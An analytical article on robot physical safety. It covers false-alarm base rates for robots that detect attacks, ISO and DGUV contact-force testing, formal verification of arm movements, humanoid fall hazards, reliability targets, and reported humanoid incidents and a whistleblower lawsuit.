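Even a very accurate robot would make many mistakes if real attacks were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one encounter in a million is a real attack, and that the robot detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of harmless encounters. In a million encounters, it would almost certainly detect the one real attack, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms.

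If *p* is the share of encounters that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

*P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

With the figures above, *P* is about 0.001, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent hardly changes this. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the alarms to be real.

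At these rates, a robot that observes 1,000 encounters a day in a care home would raise one false alarm a day and see one real attack in nearly three years, so the staff would soon switch it off if it used force at every alarm.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is probably too low. The best comparison would be the rate at which a robot's software mistakes harmless contact for violence. *EmbodiSafety* instead measures how often models needlessly restrict safe tasks, but this gives a rough idea of how readily current models classify situations as dangerous. If GPT-6 Astra's rate of 26.3 per cent applied to violence, there would be about 263,000 false alarms for each real attack. The true rate would almost certainly be lower, because Cui and colleagues chose difficult scenes and most encounters between people are plainly peaceful. But even a rate a hundred times lower would be more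 than twice the assumed 0.1 per cent.

Benchmarks of this size can't confirm rates as low as the example requires. The ASIMOV-2.0 videos include 193 clips without a realistic injury, so a single mistake among them gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. About a third of the clips show an injury, far more than in ordinary life, so a model that raises the alarm readily looks better on the test than it would in a care home. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur less than once in a million encounters, a developer would need about three million harmless encounters without a false alarm.

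The result depends heavily on how common attacks are where the robot works. On a secure ward where one encounter in 1,000 is an attack, the same detector would be right about half the time when it flagged one. A manufacturer could therefore make a much better case for a robot that guards a place with frequent violence than for one that guards a quiet street.

Requiring two detectors to agree would also reduce false alarms. If each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million harmless encounters. In practice the rate would be higher because their errors would overlap, since a rough hug can look like an assault from two camera angles.

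The better answer is to make most false alarms harmless. Cooney and colleagues would have a robot speak, call for help or sound a siren before it used force. Suppose that asking "Is everything all right?" cleared up 99 of every 100 false alarms. About ten false alarms would remain for each real attack, and a human operator could check them if there were time. There may not be time, because asking the question takes seconds that the victim needs. An operator who sees hundreds of false alarms for each real one may also start dismissing alarms without checking them properly.

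How many mistakes are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. If there are 1,000 false alarms for each real attack, using force at every alarm does more good than harm only if the injury it prevents is at least 1,000 times as bad as seizing someone by mistake. That ratio might be acceptable for pulling a pedestrian out of the way of a bus, since many people would accept 1,000 sore arms to save one life, though not 1,000 falls onto the pavement. The robot can also predict a collision from speed and distance, which should produce fewer false alarms than interpreting someone's intentions. Using defensive force at the same ratio would mean holding about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker, some of whom would be frightened, fight back and get hurt.

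## How contact limits are tested and proved for a known task

A few measurements may be enough to show that a factory arm stays within its contact limits, whereas it would take millions of encounters to show that a robot almost never mistakes harmless encounters for attacks. The arm may need so few because the engineer knows the tool, the program, the workbench and which parts of a worker's body could get in the way. With some further assumptions, the engineer can also prove that the energy of a collision will stay below a set limit, even when the robot plans its own movements.

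### Measuring a contact

Annex N of ISO 10218-2 gives 17 pages of guidance on validating power and force limiting (PFL) applications. ISO/PAS 5672:2023 covers the measuring device and how to use it. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), a review of 68 studies, reports that ISO/PAS 5672 grew out of a 2018 American technical report and that ISO included some of the PAS's procedures in the 2025 standard. ISO sells both texts, but DGUV's free guide describes a full procedure.

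Suppose a robot arm places metal brackets in a fixture on a bench. The arm might press a worker's hand against the fixture when she reaches in to straighten a bracket, or she might walk into the moving arm. The engineer lists these contacts and chooses which to measure. DGUV accepts measurements of a few selected contacts if the layout and the robot's paths are well designed. Clamping of the hands and forearms usually determines the result. If the design can't prevent clamping, it should at least confine it to the arms and hands.

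The engineer then looks for the worst position and speed. At the same speed, an arm can hit harder in some positions than in others, because the share of its mass that the person feels changes with position. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes 98 measurements on each robot at various distances and heights, and another 117 on one robot to check whether turning its base made a difference. If the robot runs a fixed program, the engineer needs to test only the places where that program could bring the arm into contact with a person. The test speed should be the highest that the robot's safety functions allow, which may be faster than the program normally runs.

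A measuring device takes the place of the body part. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* describes the usual design as a force sensor in a rigid housing, topped by a spring, a padded plate and a pressure-sensitive foil. The engineer changes the spring and padding to imitate different parts of the body. For a hand, DGUV specifies a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre under seven millimetres of firm padding. For the abdomen, the spring is 10 newtons per millimetre and the padding is softer and three times as thick. If the robot can't reach the head and neck, the engineer may use the stiff hand spring for every measurement, since changing springs has made little difference in practice.

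The engineer fixes the device where the hand would be and runs the robot into it. The device records the force at least 1,000 times a second, and a filter removes vibrations faster than 100 hertz. The recording usually shows a sharp peak, followed by a steady force if the robot keeps pressing. In a clamping test, the steady force must stay within the quasi-static limit and the peak within the transient limit. In a free collision, only the peak matters, because a real person would recoil. The device stays fixed in this test too, so that the engineer can repeat it and get the same result.

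The readings below are invented, for a gripper that traps the back of the worker's non-dominant hand.

| Measurement | Reading | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 230 N | 280 N | Pass |
| Steady force | 120 N | 140 N | Pass |
| Peak pressure | 310 N/cm² | 380 N/cm² | Pass |
| Steady pressure | 215 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² | Fail |

The application fails on one reading, probably because the gripper has a narrow edge. Slowing the robot might not help, since the steady pressure depends on how hard the motors push. The engineer could lower the force setting or round off the edge, then measure again.

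A pass applies only to the application that the engineer tested. DGUV calls for new measurements after a change of program or equipment, and for yearly inspections because joints and brakes wear. In 2017 it hoped that simulation would eventually replace measurement, but Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of the standard still requires physical measurements to show that the limits are met, though engineers may use simulation to find possible collision points.

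The same equipment could test some kinds of protective force. Commercial devices have upper limits between 300 and 1,000 newtons, according to *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022). Those with higher limits could measure a chest compression of 460 newtons, but not the 1,700 newtons calculated earlier for catching a fall.

### How accurate the readings are

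Zimmermann and colleagues at DGUV's occupational safety institute compared three commercial devices by striking each one with a motor-driven rod and with a pendulum carrying a known energy of 0.5 or 1 joule.

Each device gave consistent readings in repeated pendulum blows, with a standard deviation that averaged between 0.4 and 1.4 per cent, depending on the device. Peak forces varied more between devices, by about 5 per cent on average and by up to 10 per cent with the same settings. These differences grew with softer padding, partly because one manufacturer used foam where the other two used rubber.

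A 5 per cent difference between measuring devices matters when a robot is close to its limit. If one device measures 135 newtons, another could measure 142 for the same application, which would then fail the 140-newton limit for a clamped hand. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that such differences could distort competition and weaken protection, presumably because a company could choose the device that gives the lowest reading. An engineer can allow for a 10 per cent difference by aiming for about 127 newtons instead of 140.

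One device also read too high in fast impacts. Its moving parts weighed about 1.5 kilograms and swung on the spring after the blow, so its peak readings were 10 to 25 per cent above the steady force. That error does not endanger the worker, though it may make the company run the robot more slowly than necessary.

A reading that is too low is more dangerous, and very short impacts can produce one. Hartmann and colleagues describe the device as a mass on a damped spring, for which

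*F = ma + cv + kx*

The true force on the measuring device is *F* = *ma* + *cv* + *kx*, where *m*, *a* and *v* are the mass, acceleration and speed of its moving plate, *x* is the distance the plate has compressed the spring, and *c* and *k* are the damping and stiffness. The device reports only the spring force, *kx*. In a slow push, the other two terms are close to zero, so the reading is accurate. If an impact ends before the spring has had time to compress, *kx* never reaches *F*. Hartmann and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened with impacts shorter than about a hundredth of a second. Contacts that short are most likely when a hard tool hits a part of the body with little flesh over the bone.

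The test set-up can affect the result more than the measuring device does. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 metres per second, with an average force of 98 newtons and a spread of 44 either way. The device's supplier gives its maximum error as only 3 newtons, so most of the spread must have come from elsewhere. Some of it was probably real variation in force, because a robot hits harder in some positions, but the reading also depended on whether the robot struck the middle of the device squarely. Added foam also lowered the readings, and the average would have been about 117 newtons without it.

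The paper describes these results as safe under a limit of 140 newtons, but that limit applies to each contact, not to the average. If the spread is a standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, about one impact in six exceeded 140 newtons, or one in three after correcting for the foam. Those impacts could still have complied if the high readings were brief peaks, for which the limit is twice as high.

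### Tests for weak robots and service robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 includes a test for the maximum force of Class I robots, the small, slow machines that may exert no more than 50 newtons. The American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the test among the main changes. Because the test measures the robot itself, a manufacturer can run it before anyone has chosen a tool or a task.

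A force of 50 newtons is below every force limit in DGUV's table, but applied through an edge with an area of a quarter of a square centimetre, it would exceed the pressure limit for the back of the non-dominant hand. The company that fits the tool therefore still has to check the pressure. A Class I robot would also be poorly suited to rescue, because with 50 newtons it would need about 1.7 seconds to move the pedestrian one metre, compared with 0.94 seconds at the forearm limit.

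The technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 (ISO, 2020) describes how to test service robots against the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. It includes one test for injury in collisions and another for force control in "intended and unintended contact", so a laboratory can test a deliberate grip as well as an accidental bump. Testers use dummies instead of people where possible, and may disconnect the robot's obstacle sensors to make sure it hits the dummy.

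The general test conditions are those of a laboratory. The robot is fully charged, the temperature is between 10 and 30 degrees, and the floor normally has good grip. Within those conditions, testers use the worst case where they can. The manufacturer uses its own risk assessment to decide which tests apply.

ISO acknowledged in 2020 that few people had used or evaluated these methods, and that there were too few suitable laboratories for formal round-robin tests, in which several laboratories test the same thing and compare their results. Nobody therefore knew how closely two laboratories would agree. Zimmermann and colleagues later made a similar comparison for three measuring devices.

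The technical report also has a clause on the "reliability of autonomous decisions and actions". The only test listed there is for identifying objects, and it has no heading for pass/fail criteria, unlike the tests for collisions and force control. A laboratory could therefore use the report to check how hard the care home robot grips the man with the stick, but would get little help in judging whether the robot should have gripped him.

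### Checking every movement before the robot makes it

Measurements cover only the contacts that an engineer thought to test, and a robot that plans its own movements may make others. *Formal verification* addresses this gap by proving mathematically that a system can't break a stated rule, provided that certain assumptions hold. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) applies it to contact between people and robot arms. The paper's system, SARA shield, was developed at the Technical University of Munich and sits between the motors and the software that plans the robot's movements.

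The shield first calculates everywhere the person could be in the next moment. It takes the measured position of each body part and assumes that the part could move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second. After a tenth of a second, a hand could be anywhere within 16 centimetres of where it started, plus an allowance for measurement errors and delays. The shield encloses all these positions in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends.

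The shield does the same for the robot, using the next small step of the planned movement followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. If the robot's capsules and the person's never overlap, contact is impossible and the step is safe. If they overlap, the shield calculates the most kinetic energy the robot could have on contact and compares it with a limit for that body part.

If the whole sequence passes, the robot takes the step; otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which Thumm and colleagues treat as safe, and it never takes a step without a verified way of coming to rest again. It therefore always has a safe stop available, however badly the planning software performs. On the group's test robot, the shield repeated the check about 167 times a second.

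The energy limit also depends on whether the robot could trap the body part. A blow from a sharp tool does much less harm to a hand that can move away than to one pinned to a table. The shield rules out trapping if the hand can't reach both the robot and a fixed surface, if the gap between them is wider than the hand, or if the robot is moving away from the surface. It makes similar checks for a hand between two parts of the robot. The table gives some of the limits, in joules.

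| Body part | Blunt tool, trapped or free | Sharp edge, trapped | Sharp edge, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The earlier formula relating energy to force, *E = F²/2k*, shows how much the tool matters. For a hand with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, 0.49 joules corresponds to a peak force of about 271 newtons, and 0.02 joules to only about 55.

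### What the experiments found

Thumm and colleagues tested how much the shield slows a robot down. They recorded six people doing five tasks at a bench, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each, then simulated a robot working in the same space under different safety methods. The table shows how much of its movement the robot completed with a blunt tool, compared with an unrestricted robot.

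| Safety method | Movement completed | Provably safe under the group's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone comes within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The fixed speed limit fails because a sharp tool can injure someone even at 0.25 metres per second. The shield lets the robot move faster most of the time and slows it when a dangerous contact becomes possible.

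The robot was switched off during the recordings, so nobody was reacting to it. But when people worked beside a real moving arm, the shield achieved 93.7 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for stopping at the last moment. The close match with the simulation suggests that it was realistic for these tasks, although six people are too few to represent how a whole workforce moves.

The group also ran 100 clamping tests, covering five body parts and four tool shapes, to check whether the robot kept to its limits. A certified measuring device never recorded a force above the limit. The researchers entered the position of the imaginary person by hand, so the tests checked energy control but not the tracking of people.

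In tests of free contact, the robot struck a pendulum 145 times, and the researchers used the height of the pendulum's swing to calculate the energy it received. Every result was below the set limit. This is weaker evidence, because a pendulum can receive less energy than the robot had. The robot's effective mass was about 4.3 kilograms, so the lightest pendulum, at 1.1 kilograms, would have received only about two-thirds of the robot's energy even in a perfectly elastic collision. Thumm and colleagues note that the energy readings at higher speeds were far below the limit, which may mean that the collisions were not elastic as they had assumed.

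The paper describes the method as certifiable. But under the 2025 industrial standard, a company would still have to measure contact forces, because a calculation can't replace the physical test. The proof would add protection against movements that nobody had measured.

### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only if its description of the robot, the person and the surroundings is correct. The main assumptions are these:

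| Assumption | Basis for it in the Munich work |
|---|---|
| Sensors locate the person within a known error and delay | A motion-tracking system |
| No part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | A figure from ISO 13855, a machinery standard |
| The person does not move into the robot and make the impact worse | Common practice in PFL research |
| The arm follows its planned path within a known error | The robot's controller, with earlier work on proving such bounds |
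| The model of the robot's mass and movement is correct, and its parts are rigid | The known design of the arm |
| The map includes every surface that could trap someone | A fixed workplace |
| No body part is thicker than that of 95 per cent of people, unless someone tells the system | A German standard on body measurements |
| The tool's shape, and the energy at which it injures, are known | ISO's limits and laboratory injury studies |

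Most of these assumptions are reasonable at a workbench, where an engineer can map the table, weigh the tool and check the cameras. Some of the injury data are less certain, because the limits for sharp tools depend on human skin behaving like the animal dewclaws used in the experiments. The engineer also has to know the stiffness of the body part to convert the energy limits into forces.

The assumption about people moving into the robot is the most generous, because the shield accounts only for the robot's own speed. If the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and a worker's hand comes towards it at 1.6, they collide at 2.1 metres per second, with about 18 times the impact energy there would be if the hand were still. Workers who know the robot will usually avoid such a collision, but a man fighting it will not. The lunge in the earlier calculation, at two metres per second, is also faster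 than the shield's assumed maximum for human movement.

The proof covers the first impact but not the push that may follow. In the clamping tests, a separate force sensor on the tool made the robot react within a tenth of a second. Thumm and colleagues leave the choice of such a system to the engineer. Showing that a robot could safely hold a person's wrist would require another proof for the grip.

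An engineer could raise the energy limit for a rescue without changing the calculation method. The harder problem is the assumption that a stopped robot is safe. This is nearly always true at a workbench. During a rescue, however, the shield will halt the robot midway if it can't verify the next part, just as a protective stop would. To prove the rescue safe, the engineer would have to replace stopping with another fallback, such as finishing the pull at a lower force, and show that the robot could always carry it out in time.

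## Why those tests do not settle safety in homes, streets and other unstructured places

An engineer can't know in advance who will be near a robot in a family kitchen or on a pavement, which parts of their bodies it could touch, or whether it can stop without hurting anyone. Some companies still plan to put humanoids in homes, and most humanoids pose the added risk of falling on people nearby.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at IEEE, an international association of engineers. The group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. It found that existing safety standards assume a fixed or stable base, so each humanoid maker has to prove safety without an agreed method.

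Research has concentrated on building safer machines. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most deal with physical safety, including collision avoidance, joints that yield on contact, and control systems that cope with faults and falls. Fewer deal with standards, which Sárosi finds have lagged behind the technology.

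### Contacts that nobody can list

The factory procedure starts with a list of possible contacts. Suppose a humanoid could touch someone with any of 12 parts of its body, in 50 postures, while carrying one of four loads. Measuring each combination at DGUV's 29 points on the human body would take 69,600 tests, or nearly six working years at ten minutes each. Even then, the tests would not account for whether the person had a wall, a mattress or a flight of stairs behind them.

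Engineers testing a robot at a workbench measure only the few worst combinations, because the robot's fixed program rules out the rest. A household robot plans new movements all day around people who sit on floors, sleep on sofas and reach under its arms, so engineers can't be confident that they have found the worst combinations.

Prather and Keller suggest standard tests in which a humanoid walks on uneven ground, carries a load, handles objects, recovers from a fall, hands something to a person and stands while someone pushes it. They acknowledge that the possible combinations outnumber the tests anyone could write, and that nobody has proved that humanoids which do well in such tests will do well at work.

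The contact limits may not suit humanoids either. They apply to single arms that share a task with their users, and Prather and Keller consider chance contact with bystanders generally outside the limits' scope. They call the right limits for humanoids "completely unknown", partly because a whole moving body spreads force differently from an arm.

A robot limited to 50 newtons, like ISO's Class I machines, mostly does not need a list, although it could still have sharp edges or fall on someone.

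### Children and frail people

The pain thresholds came from tests on healthy adults. Children differ from adults in how easily they bruise, and their height also changes which limit applies. A robot arm swinging 1.1 metres above the floor would hit a man of average height in the abdomen, where DGUV allows a transient force of 220 newtons. It would hit a typical six-year-old in the face, where DGUV gives no transient limit and instead tells engineers to keep the head out of reach. Parents can't arrange a home so that a robot's arms never come level with a child's head.

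The risk also depends on the person's weight. A steady push of 140 newtons is just within the quasi-static limit for the chest. Ignoring friction with the floor, it accelerates a 70-kilogram adult at 2 metres per second squared and a 20-kilogram child at 7. After 0.3 seconds, the adult is moving at 0.6 metres per second and the child at 2.1, and the child may hit furniture. The push could therefore injure the child even if her chest tolerated as much force as an adult's.

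Prather and Keller rank robots' interactions with people on a five-level scale of how demanding they are, with children, old people and patients at the top, above untrained adults. They describe support for elderly and disabled people as one of the highest-stakes uses of humanoids, and say that holding someone to help them out of bed is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots.

People may also misjudge the robot. In the study group's survey of experts and laypeople, which received 50 responses, the most common view about appearance was that a human shape leads people to overestimate a robot's abilities, including how much it can sense. An employer can train workers not to walk behind a humanoid, but a visiting grandchild may assume that it can see her because it has a face.

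### Controllers that learn

A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint calls traditional industrial robots "deterministic", because they follow fixed rules and produce a constant result, and calls humanoids that use AI for several jobs "probabilistic". If an arm repeats one path, a measurement of its motion is good evidence of how it will move later. A learned controller may base a robot's movements on camera images, so a robot that passed its tests in bright rooms full of adults may move differently in a dim bedroom with a child under a blanket.

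Prather and Keller's scale of robot learning runs from machines that learn nothing to machines in which one continuously learning system controls everything. A robot at the top of the scale may no longer behave as it did when the laboratory tested it. DGUV requires new measurements whenever a program changes, so such a robot would need constant testing.

A developer can avoid this by freezing the software before the test, but then the robot can't adapt to surprises in the home. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares data for AI developers, argues that robots need to learn from every unexpected situation and failure. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports Cass's estimate that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems for such learning. iMerit has a commercial interest in the problem, but the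 argument is sound. A developer could reconcile testing with learning by collecting failures from many robots and releasing updates in batches, with new tests for each batch.

Formal proofs like those for the Munich shield can guarantee a limit on collision energy, however bad the learned software's plan is. But they assume that the robot is safe once it has stopped.

### When stopping makes the robot fall

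If a protective stop cuts the power to a two-legged humanoid, the robot may collapse. Prather and Keller point out that locking the joints doesn't solve the problem, since the robot may lock in an unbalanced pose and fall over.

The energy released when a mass *m* falls through a height *h* is

*E = mgh*

If an 80-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops from 0.9 metres all the way to the floor, the fall releases about 700 joules (80 × 9.81 × 0.9). That is roughly 440 times the chest impact limit of about 1.6 joules in the earlier example.

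Only part of this energy would reach a person, because the floor and the robot's own joints would absorb much of it, and a glancing blow would transfer little. But one part in 440 would be enough to reach the limit, and the robot would release that much early in its fall. If it topples like a rigid post, it has released *mgh*(1 − cos *θ*) by the time it leans at an angle *θ*. The energy released passes 1.6 joules at just under four degrees and reaches about 95 joules at 30 degrees.

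These figures show that a falling humanoid can't be assumed to stay within the limits for ordinary contact. They don't measure how badly the fall would hurt someone, because the chest limit protects against pain and slight injury. The robot may also come to rest on top of the person. If half its weight lay on someone's chest, the force would be about 390 newtons, nearly three times the quasi-static limit, and would continue until somebody lifted the robot off.

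The average humanoid in the study group's data weighs 66 kilograms and stands 163 centimetres tall. With its centre of mass at half its height, it could release about 530 joules in a fall. All but two makers cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

A person near a falling robot has little time to move away. A rigid robot 1.8 metres tall that starts to fall from rest, leaning four degrees, reaches the floor in about 1.35 seconds. A care home resident who walks at half a metre per second would cover less than 0.7 metres in that time, even if she reacted at once.

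Prather and Keller list five possible responses to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column gives the main difficulty with each.

| Level | Robot's response | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything | It may collapse at once |
| 1 | Applies brakes | A locked pose can still topple |
| 2 | Curls up to take less space | It ignores who is nearby |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe position | It needs power, working sensors and time |
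| 4 | Always moves so that a failure won't endanger people | There may be people on every side |

The higher levels make balance part of the safety system. The robot may have to swing an arm or take a step to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. Safety standards typically require that stopping a robot create no new hazards, but a humanoid may have no way to stop that meets this requirement in every situation. Prather and Keller conclude that designers can reduce the danger from falls but can't eliminate it.

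Using force on someone makes balance harder still. When a robot pulls a pedestrian by the forearm at the 160-newton limit, she pulls on it equally hard. If the 80-kilogram robot stands with its centre of mass 12 centimetres behind its toes, a steady forward pull of about 80 newtons at a height of 1.2 metres is enough to tip it. To pull her with 160 newtons, it has to lean back or put one foot well forward. If its grip then slips, it may fall backwards onto someone else, and if it loses power, she may pull it down on top of her.

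### Three million hours without a failure

A maker might hope to avoid these problems by running many robots for a long time and counting the failures. Suppose that the target is fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper bound for performance level (PL) d. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

*P = e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>

For 95 per cent confidence, a robot that only just missed the target should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing. If *P* is 0.05 and *λ* is one in a million, *T* is about 3 million hours. One robot would have to run continuously for 342 years to reach that total, and 1,000 robots would need about four months. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

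A large company could therefore complete the test, but the result would apply only to similar conditions. Three million hours in warehouses would be poor evidence about homes with toddlers. A software update that changed how the robot moves would also weaken the earlier evidence. If the company updated its 1,000 robots every month, no version would run long enough to complete the test.

Engineers normally calculate performance levels instead, using the failure rates of components and how well the system detects faults or continues working despite them. This makes sense for a relay or a position sensor, because engineers can measure how often it fails without knowing where it will be used.

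Performance levels also don't measure errors of judgement, such as mistaking a hug for an assault. Prather and Keller similarly argue that failures per hour describe a robot's balance poorly, because balance depends on what the robot is doing and what is around it. They recommend learning from self-driving cars, where ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken.

They also find existing requirements vague. For collaborative robots, the requirements don't come close to setting a target success rate for identifying nearby people. A maker can therefore run the robot for millions of hours and still have no agreed rate to compare the results with.

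### What an exception adds to the proof

A robot that must never exceed 160 newtons on a forearm needs a reliable way to measure or limit force. If the rule allows an exception when a life is in danger, the robot also needs an equally reliable way to recognise that danger.

Suppose the force limit fails *f* times an hour and the robot wrongly decides to lift it *j* times an hour. When both rates are small, the robot wrongly uses extra force about *f + j* times an hour. If *f* is one in two million and *j* is one in 1,000, wrong decisions cause about 2,000 times as many errors as failures of the limit, so a better force sensor would barely reduce the total. The robot in the earlier care home example raised one false alarm a day. If it lifted the limit each time, the failure rate would be about 42,000 times the upper bound for PL d.

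The evidence needed is also different, because no instrument measures whether a life is in danger. Testers would have to stage emergencies and harmless scenes that resemble them, then compare the robot's decisions with those of human judges, who may disagree with one another. Testers would also have to consider people who try to deceive the robot, such as an attacker who calls for help and points to his victim as the aggressor.

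If the camera stops working, the robot can keep to the ordinary force limit, which leaves everyone as safe as they would be without the exception. That default doesn't help when the software makes an error with high confidence, because it detects no fault. The exception also creates a new kind of mistake, in which the robot misses a real emergency and someone the maker had promised to protect dies.

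A second fixed limit would reduce the harm from false alarms. For example, a separate safety function might cap the robot's force at 300 newtons in an emergency. The less harm the extra force could do, the less reliable the robot's judgement that there is an emergency would need to be. But even PL b, which ISO accepts for its weakest class of industrial robot, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running.

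This argument is strongest against a general exception. A robot certified only to catch people wearing a harness makes a narrower judgement, and the harness requirement limits whom it can seize by mistake.

### Injuries, near misses and a lawsuit

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government research agency, counted 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, so the count is a poor guide to the risk from robots that walk among the public.

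Humanoid makers say they know of nobody whom a humanoid has seriously injured or killed, according to Mint. This is mildly reassuring, but the makers have an interest in the answer, and the report doesn't give how many hours humanoids have spent near people. Agility Robotics' machines at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, so their hours provide little evidence about contact with people. Even a million hours among people without a serious injury would be compatible with a rate of three serious injuries per million hours. For someone who spent 2,000 hours a year beside such a robot, the risk would be about 0.6 per cent a year.

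Less serious incidents have already happened. A video that spread in June 2026 shows a humanoid robot kicking a boy during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 in a clown wig and cites a Shanghai newspaper's report that the boy was not seriously hurt. His mother complained that staff were slow to react. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes the boy clutching his chest and doubling over, and cites Chinese state media as reporting that the park paused the performance.

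Neither article says whether the robot was following a fixed routine or had a human operator. The robot performed a kick from its act while a child was standing too close. As far as the articles show, nothing broke, so a perfect score for component reliability would not have protected him. A force limit might have softened the blow, but the obvious safeguards would have been a barrier and a system that stopped the show when someone came within reach.

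NDTV also reports that a robot tripped and fell at a school sports day in Xinjiang the month before, then kicked towards the other performers, who backed away. NDTV attributes the trip to confusion caused by the number of people present. That would fit the concern about unfamiliar scenes, but NDTV cites no investigation, and a simple loss of balance could look the same.

The most serious claims come from a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports Gruendel's claims that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and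 that one malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel also alleges that executives "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors.

Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods. These accounts date from the first days of the suit, before a court had tested the evidence, so they can't establish how dangerous the robots are. But they illustrate a problem with relying on makers to verify their own machines, since outsiders may learn of a malfunction only when an employee complains.

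### Separate controllers and outside sensors

One remedy is a safety controller separate from the software that plans the robot's work. Agility's humanoid, Digit, has one that provides safety functions to PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Digit also has an emergency stop button and a "Category 1" stop, which keeps power on while the robot slows down and then removes it. This is better for a walking robot than cutting the power at once, provided the robot reaches a stable position before the power goes off.

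Early humanoid robots had few safety features. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that the third generation of the company's Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. According to Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told an industry conference that humanoids lacked even a basic emergency stop button.

A separate controller works well for faults it can measure, such as a joint moving too fast, but it can't correct a judgement if it relies on the same mistaken interpretation of the scene. The chip company Nvidia has announced a system that interprets sensor data to decide whether the robot should stop or keep working. Amit Goel, who directs robotics work there, told the Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to communicate often. Frequent communication should reduce needless stops, but the more information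 the two share, the more likely they are to make the same mistake.

Nvidia also runs an accredited inspection laboratory, according to CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system*. The laboratory helps companies prepare for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. That preparation could catch design errors early, but an outside body still has to decide what must be proven about the robot.

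Sensors mounted around the workspace can detect what the robot's own sensors can't. Fort Robotics makes controllers that combine information from several sources to give a humanoid robot a person's position and pose. In a warehouse, such sensors could warn the robot of someone coming round a corner. At home, this would mean putting cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, where many falls happen and people least want to be watched. On the street, the robot would usually have only its own sensors to detect a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

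An emergency stop also has to be within reach. Prather and Keller note that a button on the robot's body forces someone to approach a machine that may be about to fall. They suggest that designers may need new kinds of remote stop that people with disabilities can also use. They would give a human supervisor an active role, including the power to override the robot, where people are likely to be present and events are hard to predict. That supervisor would face the same limits on time and vision as a police operator.

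### Robots that sit down, and robots that cannot fall

Agility's latest model, Digit 5, monitors its surroundings for people and moves away, stops or sits down when they approach. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. The video does not show how often the robot detects people in time.

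A robot can reduce the danger from a fall by kneeling. If the 80-kilogram robot lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 metres to 0.4, the most energy it can release in a fall drops from about 700 joules to about 310. That is still nearly 200 times the chest limit, but a kneeling robot also has a wider base and is less likely to topple. The robot has to detect the person early enough to kneel, and it must not kneel on a child or a dog.

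Neura Robotics, a German company, has a different plan for its 80-kilogram humanoid. If a joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building", as the Journal paraphrased the company's founder. Falling straight down should endanger a smaller area than toppling over, but it would still trap anyone lying or crawling underneath.

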